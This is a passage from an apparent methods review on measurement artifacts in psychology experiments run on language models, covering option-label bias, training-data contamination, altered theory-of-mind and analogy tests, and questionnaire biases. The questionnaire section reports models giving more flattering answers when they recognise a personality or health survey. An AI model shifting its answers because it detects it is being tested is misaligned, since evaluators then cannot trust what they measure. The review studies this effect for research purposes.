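| Invented words | Machines called "dax" and "wug" | Most differences in frequency and meaning | Associations with the sound of a word |

F and J lie under the index fingers on a standard keyboard, so human experiments often use them for choices between two options. They also avoid the implied ranking of A and B or 1 and 2. But replacing colours with F and J doesn't counterbalance the labels. If F is always the risky option, a model's preference for the letter F looks like a preference for risk.

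*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses A and B as neutral answer labels in some items and counterbalances which answer each letter stands for. Other items keep "Yes" and "No", which are harder to replace because a model answering "A" for yes must first match the letter to its answer.

Invented words can still carry associations. In the experiment with names such as Corla and Corlak, models guessed a person's gender from the final sound of a name they had never seen. An invented word may also take several tokens, which makes it unusable in a format that accepts only one. If two words share their first token, the first token of the answer can't show which option the model chose.

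### What CogBench changed and what it left in place

For the instrumental learning task, Coda-Forno and colleagues randomly drew two letters for each of the four casinos without replacement, so no two machines shared a name. Drawing eight letters from the alphabet with replacement would produce at least one repeat about 70% of the time. Random draws still mix common and rare letters. If all 26 letters are in the pool, A or I will appear in 53% of runs.

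The balloon task has six ways to assign A, B and C to the three types of balloon. With CogBench's default of ten runs, the six can't occur equally often. For example, A has a 21% chance of standing for the safest type in at least five of the ten runs. Twelve runs, with each assignment used exactly twice, would balance the letters completely.

These letters only name the balloons. The model answers with a number, and in the printed prompt 1 means "skip" and 0 means "inflate", so shuffling A, B and C does not remove a preference for one number. A model that always answers 1 never pumps, and one that always answers 0 pumps until every balloon bursts. A preference for one number could therefore explain the extreme strategies in CogBench, but a missing pump count could also explain them. The coding may also be confusing, because programmers usually use 1 for "yes" or "on" and 0 for "no" or "off".

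The temporal discounting task measures whether a player prefers a smaller sum now to a larger one later. In all the printed baseline questions, the sooner payment is Option 1. The baselines cover a small gain, a large gain and a loss, and a player who always chooses the sooner payment gets 5 points on each. Four extra questions add up to 1 point each, for a maximum of 19. The sooner payment is Option 1 in three of these and Option 2 in the fourth. We can therefore work out the scores of two models that ignore the money:

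- A model that always answers 1 scores 15 + 3 = 18 and looks extremely impatient.
- A model that always answers 2 scores 0 + 1 = 1 and looks extremely patient.

Coda-Forno and colleagues described LLaMA 2 70B as short-sighted on this task and its chat version as far-sighted. A difference in how the two models respond to option numbers could produce the same contrast. The printed examples also keep earlier answers such as "I prefer option 1" in the prompt, which makes it easy for a model to repeat them.

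The paper doesn't mention swapping the payments in the discounting task or the numbers in the balloon task. The released code might do either, so researchers should check it before treating the published scores as confounded.

To test for the problem, a researcher can ask every discounting question twice, reversing the order of the payments the second time. A model that always answers 1 would score 18 the first time and 1 the second. Its average of 9.5 would make it look moderately patient, although it never chose the same payment in both orders. The researcher therefore also needs to report how often the model's choice of payment stayed the same.

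Labels do less damage in the probabilistic reasoning task. The urns, left and right in the human version, became F and J, while the balls stayed red and blue. The model answers with a probability, so it never has to name a colour or an urn. Coda-Forno and colleagues then fit this equation to its answers:

log-odds of urn F = β₀ + β₁ × log prior odds + β₂ × log likelihood ratio

The wheel of fortune sets the prior odds, and the likelihood ratio is how much the ball favours one urn over the other. If a model always adds 0.4 to the log-odds of F, it will answer 0.90 where the correct answer is 0.86. The constant β₀ absorbs this error, so the two weights stay the same.

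### Why randomising does not remove the bias

Suppose a model chooses between two machines, and the higher value of the better one adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it. The model also likes the letter F, which adds 2 if the better machine is F and subtracts 2 if it is J. The choice rates are

better machine is F: σ(1 + 2) = σ(3) ≈ 0.95

better machine is J: σ(1 − 2) = σ(−1) ≈ 0.27

If the letters are assigned at random, each case occurs half the time and the average choice rate is 0.61. Without a label prior it would have been σ(1), or 0.73. A researcher who sees only the average would calculate the effect of value as

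ln(0.61 / 0.39) ≈ 0.45

The true effect is 1. Randomising has made sure that neither machine benefits overall, but the model now seems to care less than half as much about value as it really does. This happens because the function σ flattens out near 0 and 1. The favoured letter can raise the choice rate only from 0.73 to 0.95, while the other letter lowers it all the way to 0.27. The stronger the label prior, the more of the effect disappears:

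| Effect of the label (plus or minus) | Average choice rate for the better machine | Apparent effect of value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

In the horizon task, a weak effect of value counts as random exploration. A model with a strong letter preference would seem to explore at random, although its choices are systematic. If the label effect were 1 in games with one free choice and 2 in games with six, the apparent effect of value would drop from 0.80 to 0.45. A researcher could mistake this drop for the human pattern of choosing more noisily when there are more choices left.

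A temperature of 0 makes this problem worse. In the example, the model then picks the better machine whenever it is labelled F and never when it is labelled J, so the average choice rate is exactly 0.5 and value seems to have no effect.

### Adding the label to the regression

The repair is to include the label in the equation:

log-odds of the better machine = v + ℓL

Here v is the effect of value and ℓ is the effect of the label. L is 1 if the better machine has the favoured letter and −1 if it doesn't. The choice rates of 0.95 and 0.27 correspond to log-odds of 3 and −1, so we recover both original values, v = (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and ℓ = (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

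The regression that Binz and Schulz used for random exploration already contains such a term. It predicts whether GPT-3 chooses machine J, so the constant c captures any fixed preference for J. Their regression for directed exploration predicts whether GPT-3 chooses the less familiar machine, which can be either F or J. Its constant measures a general preference for the less familiar machine, and it has no term for the letter. A preference for one letter could therefore have shrunk the weight for directed exploration towards zero. It couldn't by itself have turned a clearly positive weight into the observed −0.15, but it could have made a modest positive weight harder to detect.

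One reason to use the same two letters throughout, swapping them between the machines, is that the regression then needs only one label term. If each run draws new letters from the whole alphabet, the regression needs up to 25. With eight letters per run, any one letter appears in only about three of ten runs, too few to estimate its effect well.

If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, a researcher can avoid the problem by averaging log-odds instead of choices. In the example, the average of 3 and −1 is 1, the true effect of value. Zheng and colleagues use the same idea in a method called PriDe, which assumes that

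observed probability of a letter ∝ label prior × belief in the option behind it

PriDe estimates a model's prior preference for each option letter from a small sample of questions with reordered options, then divides it out of the answer probabilities for the remaining questions. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe on open models with a method that asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then reversed, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. With no correction, accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points depending on the letter of the correct answer. PriDe reduced this gap to 9.6 points, and the two-order method reduced it to 8.2.

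The methods differed more in how they affected individual answers. The two-order method removed about a third of the cases in which reordering changed the model's choice, while PriDe removed almost none. But the two-order method also added 6.2 points to the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, and only 2.8 points to accuracy. An exam's answer key exposes such errors, but a test of risk-taking or patience has no answer key, so a researcher could easily mistake the more stable answers for a real preference.

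### Favoured letters in learning tasks

In a learning task, a bias towards one letter also affects which outcomes the model gets. In one of CogBench's casinos, for example, machine Q wins 25% of the time and machine D wins 75%. A model biased towards the letter Q will mostly choose Q, so it may never learn that D is better.

We can add the label to the choice formula for this task:

P(machine Q) = σ(β × (V_Q − V_D) + ℓ)

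Suppose both estimated values start at 0 and ℓ is 2. The model then chooses Q first with probability 0.88. Machines pay either 0 or 1 dollar, so however often Q loses, its estimated value can't fall below 0, which is also the estimate for the untried D. The probability of choosing Q therefore stays at or above 0.88 until the model tries D. The chance that the model chooses Q on all of the first five plays is at least 0.88⁵, or about 53%.

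Without ℓ in the formula, the model's tendency to keep choosing Q after losses could be mistaken for an optimism bias, just as a habit of repeating choices could. Including ℓ corrects this, because the formula calculates the values from the outcomes the model saw. But it can't make up for the missing information about D or change how much money the model failed to win.

The first choice in each casino is a simple check for bias. The model has no information yet about the two machines, so any consistent preference must come from their names, their order or the earlier part of the prompt. Ten runs with four casinos give 40 such choices per model without extra trials. In two of the four casinos, the machines have equal odds, so a model that strongly favours one letter loses nothing and its winnings would not reveal the preference.

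### What neutral labels cost

Neutral labels can make a task harder. When Binz and Schulz changed the machines' names from F and J to 1 and 2, GPT-3's performance on the horizon task improved (β = −1.94, p < 0.001, where a negative number means less regret). Similarly, with gambles described in words, GPT-3 did no better than chance on two of the twelve prompts, both of which called the options F and J. GPT-3 may have had a stronger preference between F and J than between 1 and 2, or it may have been more used to numbered options.

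An arbitrary label also adds a step, because the model has to choose an option and then find the symbol that stands for it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats these as two stages of answering a multiple-choice question. Unusual labels can interfere with the second stage. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters labelling the answer options, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9% on MMLU and from 84.3% to 80.3% on ARC, a set of science questions. The questions and answers did not change, so the loss came from the labels. In a psychology experiment, the same kind of error would look like noisy decision-making.

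An option label can be ambiguous if the prompt already uses the same letter for something else. CogBench marks questions with "Q" and answers with "A", but its printed examples also include a machine Q and a balloon of type A. A model that writes "A" could be naming an option or starting an answer. Leaving such letters out of the pool of labels avoids this ambiguity.

Relabelling may also remove cues that people used. A person can see that a balloon has the same colour as the one that just burst, and may be more careful with red balloons from the start. If the human scores include such effects, a version with letters no longer matches the task people did. New labels can also introduce new assumptions. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) points out that changing a prompt can alter what a model infers about things the researcher left unstated. For instance, a model might take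 "Machine 1" to be the main machine.

For the balloon task, a researcher could keep the colours and shuffle which colour goes with which risk. The prompt would then describe the same kind of balloon that people saw, and no colour would always be the safe one. Colour would still need its own term in the regression, for the same reason a letter would.

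## Rewriting experiments the model may recognise

A model may recognise an experiment even after its labels are changed, for example when a red balloon is called "A" to hide its colour. Language models are trained on textbooks, papers and websites that describe famous psychology studies, often with their exact wording and usual results. A test is contaminated if the model's training data includes the test or descriptions of its usual results. A human-like answer to a contaminated test may come from descriptions of people's answers in that data.

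Some human participants also already know a task, but psychologists can ask about this and exclude them. Asking a model about its training data is much less reliable. A model that recalls a famous reasoning problem could give either the correct solution or the mistake most people make, because texts about the problem usually include both.

### Twelve famous problems

GPT-3's answers to the twelve vignettes in the 2023 study were all either correct or typical human mistakes. The Linda problem, for example, describes a woman who is outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. People tend to choose the second option, and so did GPT-3, but it can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

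Another vignette was Wason's card selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the player has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

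The order of the cards does not affect the logic. If GPT-3 had simply memorised "A and 7", it should have given the same answer again, and if it had favoured the first and last cards, it would have chosen 4 and K. Its correct answer seems to have depended on the familiar wording as a whole.

Other changes are harder to interpret. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10, as GPT-3 did. When Binz and Schulz changed the puzzle to say that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. A person might do the same if they took the second "bat" for a typo.

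Later models gave fewer human-like answers to many of these problems. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the problems may have become too easy or leaked into the training data. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found opposite trends in models from 2023 and 2024. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave one typically human answer and Claude 3 Opus gave four.

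One of the preference questions offers $1,000 and then a choice between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of another $1,000. A matching question offers $2,000 and then a choice between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the sure gain in the first question and gamble in the second.

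Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. Models could also show both trends by recalling their training text, because texts about probability problems explain the right answer, whereas texts about preferences mostly report what people chose. A researcher can't tell these explanations apart using only the published questions.

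### New numbers and a familiar design

Binz and Schulz prevented the model from recalling a particular answer by using procedural generation, in which a program writes a new prompt for every trial. The model may still recognise the experiment's design.

Take the problem about blue and green cabs. In the usual version, 15% of the cabs are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is

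(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

If a program changes the base rate in the cab problem to 30% and the witness's accuracy to 90%, the answer becomes 79%. A model that has memorised "41%" will fail, but one that has read many solutions to the problem may recognise it and apply the same formula to any numbers. Applying the formula is a real skill, but the test was meant to show whether someone considers the base rate without a hint, and the familiar cab story may remind this model to use it.

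The same applies to tasks with many trials. The payouts in the two-step task are new in every run, but published papers explain that a planner switches spaceships after finding treasure on the planet its spaceship reaches less often. A researcher therefore also needs to change the story and the wording, and check whether the behaviour persists.

### Naming the experiment

A set of experiments from August 2026 tested recognition directly. Each task came in a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. The prompt either named the psychological experiment or presented the task as routine. It also included either no persona, a sentence describing the model as cooperative and fond of group harmony, or a sentence describing it as sceptical and happy to disagree. This made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations per task.

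The published data contain 41,904 trials. Three open models took the conformity task, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took the other tasks, so most of the results are for a single model. The table shows that model's results without a persona, next to typical human values.

| Measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
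| Anchoring index | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing effect | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0.35 |
| Refusals in group allocation | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | |

In Solomon Asch's conformity task, a participant judges which of three lines matches another after several actors have given the same wrong answer. In the text version, the model read five scripted wrong answers before giving its own. It never followed the group when the prompt presented a routine task, but usually did when the prompt named the Asch conformity experiment. In some of these answers, the model identified the correct line and then said it would go with the group, so it had not misjudged the lengths.

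The model may have recognised the experiment and acted as participants are known to act, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction to conform. Giving the task the wrong name would help to separate these explanations. If the model still followed the group when the same task was called an "anchoring experiment", the word "conformity" couldn't be the whole cause. The researchers did not run this test.

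Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever conformed without a persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. With the cooperative persona and the experiment's name, it conformed on 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% of trials with invented strings of symbols. We would expect this drop if the behaviour depended on the familiar lines. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Llama models made more mistakes with the symbols even without a group.

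The framing effect is the share of sure choices when the prompt describes outcomes as gains, minus the share when it describes them as losses. In the named textbook version it was 99.4% − 37.5%, or about 0.62. Without the name, the model almost always took the sure option under both descriptions. The effect was larger on invented content, at 0.79, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook percentages. It may have learned the general rule that people gamble to avoid losses, and applied it once it was told what the experiment was about. Each version used only one scenario, though, so the difference could come from the scenarios themselves.

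The sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing project because of money already spent, was absent or close to zero in all twelve combinations. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. This revealed the better choice, so a less explicit version might have produced a different result.

The persona sentences had large effects too. When the prompt named the experiment, the sceptical persona reversed the framing effect, to −0.32 and −0.46. In a sixth task, another player asked for a favour that would leave the model worse off. The cooperative model always agreed and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not the other player had first done it a favour. The persona sentences are close to instructions on how to answer, so the results are weak evidence about personality.

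### Anchoring on an invented quantity

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number that someone has just seen. In the usual index, 0 means that the number has no effect and 1 means that estimates move as far as the number does. Suppose that one group sees the number 100 and gives a median estimate of 200, while another sees 500 and estimates 400. The index is

(400 − 200) / (500 − 100) = 0.5

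On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had an index of 0 in every combination. On questions about invented quantities, its index was between 0.90 and 1.01, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. This difference might seem to show that the model has a strong bias that the textbook questions did not reveal.

But the new content changed the model's task. Suppose someone asks whether a ton of an imaginary metal costs more or less than $500, and then asks for the price. The $500 anchor is the only information the model has, so "about $500" is a reasonable answer. A model that knows the answer to a textbook question has no reason to use the anchor. People are between these two cases because they usually know something about the quantity, but not enough to be sure.

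Neither version therefore gives the model the partial knowledge that the human test relies on. A closer match would use real quantities that the model knows only roughly. The researcher could first ask for estimates without an anchor, keep the questions on which the model's answers vary moderately, and then add the anchors in new conversations. If all the content is invented, the index mainly shows that the model had no other information on which to base its estimate.

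### Refusals in the group task

In the group-allocation task, the model belongs to an arbitrary group and divides points between its own group and another. The favouritism index is the difference between the two groups' points divided by the total, so an equal split scores 0. gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 10% to 24% of trials without a persona, and in less than 5% with either persona.

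Refusals can distort the index because the remaining answers may not be typical. For example, suppose half the answers would have been unequal splits scoring 0.4 and half equal splits scoring 0, for an average of 0.20, but the model refuses 24 times in 100. If all the refusals replace equal splits, the average of the remaining answers rises to 0.26. If they all replace unequal splits, it falls to 0.14. The named textbook version gave an index between 0.21 and 0.25 without a persona or with the cooperative one. A difference in refusals could hide or create a gap of that size.

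The program at first recorded the refusals as unreadable answers because the model wrote curly apostrophes and the program searched for straight ones. A researcher who deleted unreadable answers would have missed the main result of this task.

### False beliefs and transparent bags

Altering a famous test can also make it harder. Researchers have argued about this most in tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. In one classic test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%. Michal Kosinski, who ran this and similar tests, concluded in 2023 that such models performed like nine-year-old children.

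Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that Sam no longer had a reason to believe the label:

| Change | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

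The result also depended on the question. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 did favour popcorn when it completed "She loves eating". An early version of Ullman's paper reported a failure on this question too, because an extra space in the prompt had changed the answer.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the simple ones. Ullman also didn't provide a program for generating more variations, because future models could train on them and pass without any general understanding.

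In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which the models failed. They used 14 stories about transparent containers and added one piece of information at a time. GPT-4 got 20% right at first, below the 50% it would get by guessing between the two foods. Saying that anyone could see inside made no difference. Saying that the character looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%.

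The extra words alone can't explain this, because GPT-4 scored only 27% when the story stated that the character recognised what the label said. Pi and colleagues conclude that the model was doing more than matching familiar patterns, but that it failed to infer that someone who looks into a transparent container knows what it holds.

This only partly answers Ullman's objection. Working out what people know from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind, so the added sentence supplies some of the reasoning the test was meant to measure. But the result shows that GPT-4 could use the information when given it, and so was not always repeating the textbook answer.

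The altered story may also be confusing, because it mentions that Sam reads the label even though she can see the popcorn. A reader could assume that the label matters because the writer included it. Pi and colleagues note that people also did relatively poorly on the transparent version, so a model's failure on it isn't enough to show that the model lacks an ability people have.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

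Researchers had a similar dispute about analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than college students on many such problems in a 2023 study by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu. To check whether it was relying on familiar material, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave it problems with a shuffled alphabet, which starts and ends like this:

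x y l k w b f z t n … p d i c s e

In this alphabet, b f z t changes to b f z n, because n comes after t. By the same rule, p d i c changes to p d i s.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and three GPT models analogy problems using alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved, and using lists of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse. Across all the alphabets, people solved an average of 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

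In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that problems with a shuffled alphabet require counting, which language models find difficult. To find the relation between two letters, a model has to work out how far apart they are in an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 correctly identified distances of up to two places only 10.8% of the time.

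Webb and colleagues then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and it solved the problems about as well as people. When they told it not to run code, it scored 22.5%, almost the same as the ordinary GPT-4 (21.7%). In the preprint, they also report that the code-running version did equally well with an alphabet they had not published before, so it can't have memorised the answers.

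Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting positions. They argue that a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the list. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet every time, and the previous one at least 97% of the time, but still did poorly on the analogies. They also object that the code turns the unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. When each letter is replaced by its position, b f z t → b f z n becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10.

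One test of GPT-4 requires it to name a letter's neighbour, and the other requires it to find the distance between two letters. Solving an analogy takes both skills, the second to discover the rule and the first to apply it. GPT-4 may have been good at applying rules but bad at discovering them. That would explain its low scores even if it had not relied on recall, but it would still be a weakness in part of what the analogies test.

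Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, included children aged seven to nine and tested the separate skills as well. The table gives the share of analogies solved with the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols:

| Group | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
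| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 could find the letters or symbols one or two places away about equally well in all three lists, so difficulty finding neighbours doesn't explain why its analogies got worse. The models had no trouble with rules that only repeat a character, which don't depend on the order of the list. They failed mainly on rules that required going backwards or skipping a place.

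These tests did not let the models work through the problem in writing. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work. Webb and colleagues found that written reasoning helped GPT-4 somewhat, but less than code did.

### Recent models and altered riddles

The models in these disputes date from 2024 or earlier, and counting has since become much less of an obstacle. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. Counting letters isn't the same as finding their distance in a shuffled alphabet, but a researcher repeating the analogy test today could measure both skills with reasoning switched on. If the models could find the distances but still failed the analogies, trouble with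 counting would no longer be a good explanation for the failures.

Recent models can still give a familiar answer to an altered question when they don't reason first. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs riddles with altered versions. In one riddle, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

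Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 30 such pairs without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually identified the riddles that needed no trick.

The altered riddles are easier for people and require no counting, so an added difficulty is less likely to explain the models' errors here than in the earlier disputes. The question "How is that possible?" does suggest a trick, but people were asked the same question.

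Fascendini and colleagues also tested for recall by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general weakness in reasoning should lower both scores, so it would not explain this pattern. Researchers could run the same check on false-belief stories or Wason's card task before deciding whether a failure on an altered version comes from recall.

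## Giving questionnaires to language models

In a rating questionnaire, people describe themselves by rating short statements, called items, on a numbered scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher adds up or averages the ratings and treats the result as a measure of a trait. Most personality questionnaires given to language models measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

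Some items are reverse-worded, so that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, for example, and "I keep my cool" counts against it. Before averaging, the researcher turns the ratings of reverse-worded items around:

reversed score = 6 − rating

A calm person might rate "I worry about things" 2 and "I keep my cool" 4. After the second item is reverse-scored, both items have a score of 2.

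### One item at a time or all together

Questionnaire items, like the trials of other experiments, can each have a separate conversation or share one. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, also offers a third option, a single prompt that contains all the items. This takes the least compute, but the model may not answer every item. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) sent 120 items to a DeepSeek model at once and got only about 50 answers, so it split the questionnaire into six groups of 20.

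The number of items in a prompt also affects the answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new session for each batch. GPT-4's scores moved towards the more flattering end of all five traits:

| Trait | 1 item per session | 20 items per session | Shift in human standard deviations |
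|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The other models shifted in the same direction. When the number of items per session rose from 1 to 10, Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

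Salecha and colleagues think the models answer more favourably when they recognise a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source of five randomly chosen items as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items together, so the longer prompt can't be the whole cause. Paraphrasing the items or shuffling their order made little difference, but using only reverse-worded items roughly halved the shift.

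In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) found a similar effect with questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1, played a random member of the public 100 times in each condition. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model saw all the items at once. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But the same model reported more drinking when it saw all the alcohol items at once, so no single correction would work for every questionnaire.

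The average depression score in the general population is about 3. The models' scores were implausibly high for a member of the public when the items were shown separately, and closer to the average when they were shown together, so it would be a mistake to treat the one-item answers as the model's true ones. O'Malley also points out that a longer prompt could change the answers in other ways, for instance by encouraging a more clinical tone.

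People show this context effect only in part. They also try to look good on a personality test, but they learn what it is from the title and instructions on the printed form, so the tenth item reveals little new. A model given one item per session may not identify the item as part of a test. A model given the whole list receives every item before its first answer, while people usually work down the page. Presenting the items one after another, with the original instructions, comes closest to the human procedure. *CAPE* (2025) uses a similar design, keeping all earlier questions and answers in the prompt, though the model may then repeat its earlier ratings.

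### A model that agrees with everything

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a ten-item extraversion scale. If five of the items are reverse-worded, its total is

5 × 4 + 5 × (6 − 4) = 30

The total of 30 is the midpoint of the possible range, 10 to 50. The same answers would total 40 if no items were reverse-worded, making the model look outgoing, and 20 if all of them were, making it look introverted.

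In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed with both an item and its opposite. They gave three models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the answers with those of a million people. To measure agreement bias, they flipped the scores on the reverse-worded items, so that a 4 becomes a 2, and subtracted the average of these from the average score on the ordinary items. The bias is close to 0 for the average person and would be 4 − 2 = 2 for a model that always answers 4. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had a bias of 1.5. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, which is higher than 89% of people's but not extraordinary.

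Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the bias. If F is the average rating of the ordinary items and R that of the reverse-worded items, before turning them around, then on a five-point scale

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

The model that always answers 4 has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. These formulas don't correct for flattering self-descriptions, though. A model that answers 5 to every statement describing it as kind and 1 to every statement describing it as unkind gets an agreeableness score of 5 and a bias of 0.

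Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, one item per conversation. Among people, those with a higher F usually have a lower R, and the correlation for neuroticism is −0.82. Among the models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". The correlation gives the share of the differences that comes from bias:

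share from bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

This was 9% for people and 84% for the models. Across the five traits, it ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for the models. Five models gave the same rating to all 300 items, but the correlations stayed positive when these models were excluded.

These percentages describe differences between models. If training had given all 56 models similar traits, even a moderate bias could account for most of the differences between them. Bias was also weaker in the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, than in the open models. Across the questionnaires and tasks with reverse-worded items, bias averaged 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

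### Short forms without reverse-worded items

Short forms save tokens, and in people they cost some reliability, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. In models, a short form can look more reliable than the full questionnaire if the shortening removes the reverse-worded items. With p as the share of reverse-worded items, the two formulas above imply

score = trait + bias × (1 − 2p)

In the 300-item questionnaire, 27 of the 60 neuroticism items are reverse-worded, so the proportion of reverse-worded items, p, is 0.45. A model with a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1 scores 3.1 on the full scale and 4 on a short form with no reverse-worded items.

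Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability, doesn't reveal this problem. It measures internal consistency, or how strongly the answers to different items correlate. It has the same form as the Spearman-Brown formula, with k as the number of items and r as the average correlation between them. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 questionnaires and tasks. In those with few or no reverse-worded items, r averaged 0.61 for the models. Ten such items would have an alpha of (10 × 0.61) / (1 + 9 × 0.61), or 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. Where about half the items were reverse-worded, r fell to around zero for the models and alpha could be negative, while people's answers became only somewhat less consistent.

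A high alpha can come from a model's tendency to agree with items or, in gambling tasks, from a bias toward certain option labels. A short form for models should keep equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-worded items for each trait, even if the original short form did not.

### Reversing the scale

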